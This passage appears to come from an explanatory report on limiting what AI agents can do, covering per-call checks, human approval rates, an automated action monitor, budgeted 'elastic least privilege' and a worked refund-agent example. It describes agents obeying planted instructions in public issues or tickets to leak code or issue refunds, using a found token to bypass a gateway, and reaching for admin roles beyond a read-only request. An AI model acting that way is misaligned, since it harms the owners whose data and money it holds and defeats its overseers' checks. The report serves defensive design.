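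Per-call checks can help with all five classes of scope if the company can write down what it wants to allow. They are especially useful for payments, where the danger depends on the amount and the recipient. They are harder to add to existing tools that don't describe their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers specified the fields in their replies.

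A check also fails if the agent can bypass it. A gateway wouldn't have protected PocketOS if the agent could still have used the token it found to send a request directly to Railway. The credentials have to be held by the system that does the checking, where the agent can't access them.

### Human approval and the 93% figure

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure in arguing that people tend to approve broad requests so they can get on with their work. The post doesn't say how many users or prompts Anthropic counted, or over what period.

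The figure shows that prompts rarely stopped the agent, but not that users were careless. If 93 out of 100 prompts were for harmless commands, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93%. The figure also comes from a coding agent, and people may be more careful with a payment than with a command that lists files. It would be more useful to know how often people approve something dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

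This is much better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate, which Anthropic now puts at 97%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review, because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

That check blocked 89% of the same commands. It uses a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the check stopped Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

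In Anthropic's March tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections were probably about style or approach, but they suggest that users don't approve everything automatically.

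Human approval suits rare actions that are hard to reverse, such as appointing an administrator, changing a supplier's bank details or deleting a database. It can't protect data that an agent reads in bulk, because nobody can review thousands of requests. AWS recommends human review for outgoing emails, database changes and financial transactions. If an agent answers email all day, this could produce so many approval requests that people stop reading them.

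### Less authority or fewer interruptions?

An agent with a narrow grant has to ask for additional access more often. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

Parkinson and colleagues propose managing this trade-off with *elastic least privilege*. An agent starts with a small amount of access and can temporarily get more, within limits its owner sets in advance. Extra access uses up a budget that refills over time. The owner hears about a request only if it is within the limits but exceeds the remaining budget. When a period of extra access expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its original access.

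The cost per minute is

*s* × Σ *hw*,

where the sum covers each piece of extra access. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as Willison's three conditions for a data leak. It is 1.5 if the session has met one of the three conditions and 3 if it has met two. The system refuses any access that would complete the combination.

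In the researchers' example, an agent has to fix a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds both read and write access for six minutes at 14 units a minute. This uses 93 units, whereas requesting both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. An agent that tries to save its budget therefore has a reason to request write access only when it needs it.

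Later, the agent reads a malicious instruction in a public issue to collect private code and publish it. It gets access to eight private repositories before reaching its access limit. Its owner then receives a single request for access to 22 more, which should look suspicious because the agent was only supposed to summarise some issues. The system blocks the agent from publishing anything, since publishing would meet the third condition.

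This is a simulation with invented settings, and nobody has yet shown that models will try to save their budget. The earlier experiment with privilege labels gives some reason to doubt that they will, because the labels mainly delayed agents' use of powerful tools. The access limits don't depend on the model's cooperation. They restrict how much access it can hold and for how long, but not how much harm it can do in that time. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either banning access whose misuse nobody can undo or requiring approval each time.

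### A support agent that issues refunds

Suppose a company has an AI support agent that handles 100 tickets a day, about ten of which ask for a refund. Most refunds are for about $40. The company has 10,000 recent payments it could still refund, worth $400,000 in total, and an archive of 50,000 tickets. Anyone can write a ticket, so any ticket could contain a malicious instruction.

The table shows how much harm the agent could do as the company adds each measure to the ones before it.

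| Measure added | Most the agent could wrongly refund | Tickets it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| None: an administrator's key for each service | $400,000, and it could also change prices and bank details | All 50,000, and it could delete them |
| Narrower scopes | $400,000 | All 50,000 |
| Refund access for ten minutes at a time | $100,000 in each ten minutes | All 50,000 |
| Permissions calculated for each ticket | $100,000 in each ten minutes, but only after someone approves refund access | All 50,000 |
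| A check on each call | $500 a day | Those of the customer it is helping |
| Human approval of larger refunds | $500 a day, plus anything a person wrongly approves | Those of the customer it is helping |

Narrower scopes prevent some kinds of harm entirely, such as a changed bank account, but the agent can still refund every payment. The $100,000 figure assumes that it issues 250 refunds a minute, about as fast as the accounting agent in Mandiant's case made its calls.

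Calculated permissions help with the 90 tickets that don't involve a refund. If a customer asks about opening hours, the agent's plan includes only reading the ticket and replying. A hidden instruction to issue a refund would force the agent to request another scope, which a support manager would have good reason to refuse. But on the ten refund tickets, the manager expects the request and will probably approve it.

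The check on each call reduces the possible loss most. It allows a refund only if the payment belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, the amount is no more than $50, and the day's total stays within $500. It also shows the agent only that customer's tickets and masks any passwords it recognises in them. Millstone and colleagues tested rules for protecting ticket data, but not daily totals, so the company should test the daily limit carefully before relying on it.

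Human approval slightly increases the possible loss, because it allows refunds that the check would otherwise block. The company needs it anyway, since some customers are owed more than $50. If only one or two refunds a day need approval, the manager has time to look at each one. The approval screen should show the payment and the customer's history from the company's own records, as Parkinson and colleagues advise, rather than the agent's reasons for the refund.

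A customer can still fool the agent by falsely saying that a $40 parcel never arrived. The refund would pass every rule unless the company also makes the checker look up the courier's delivery record.
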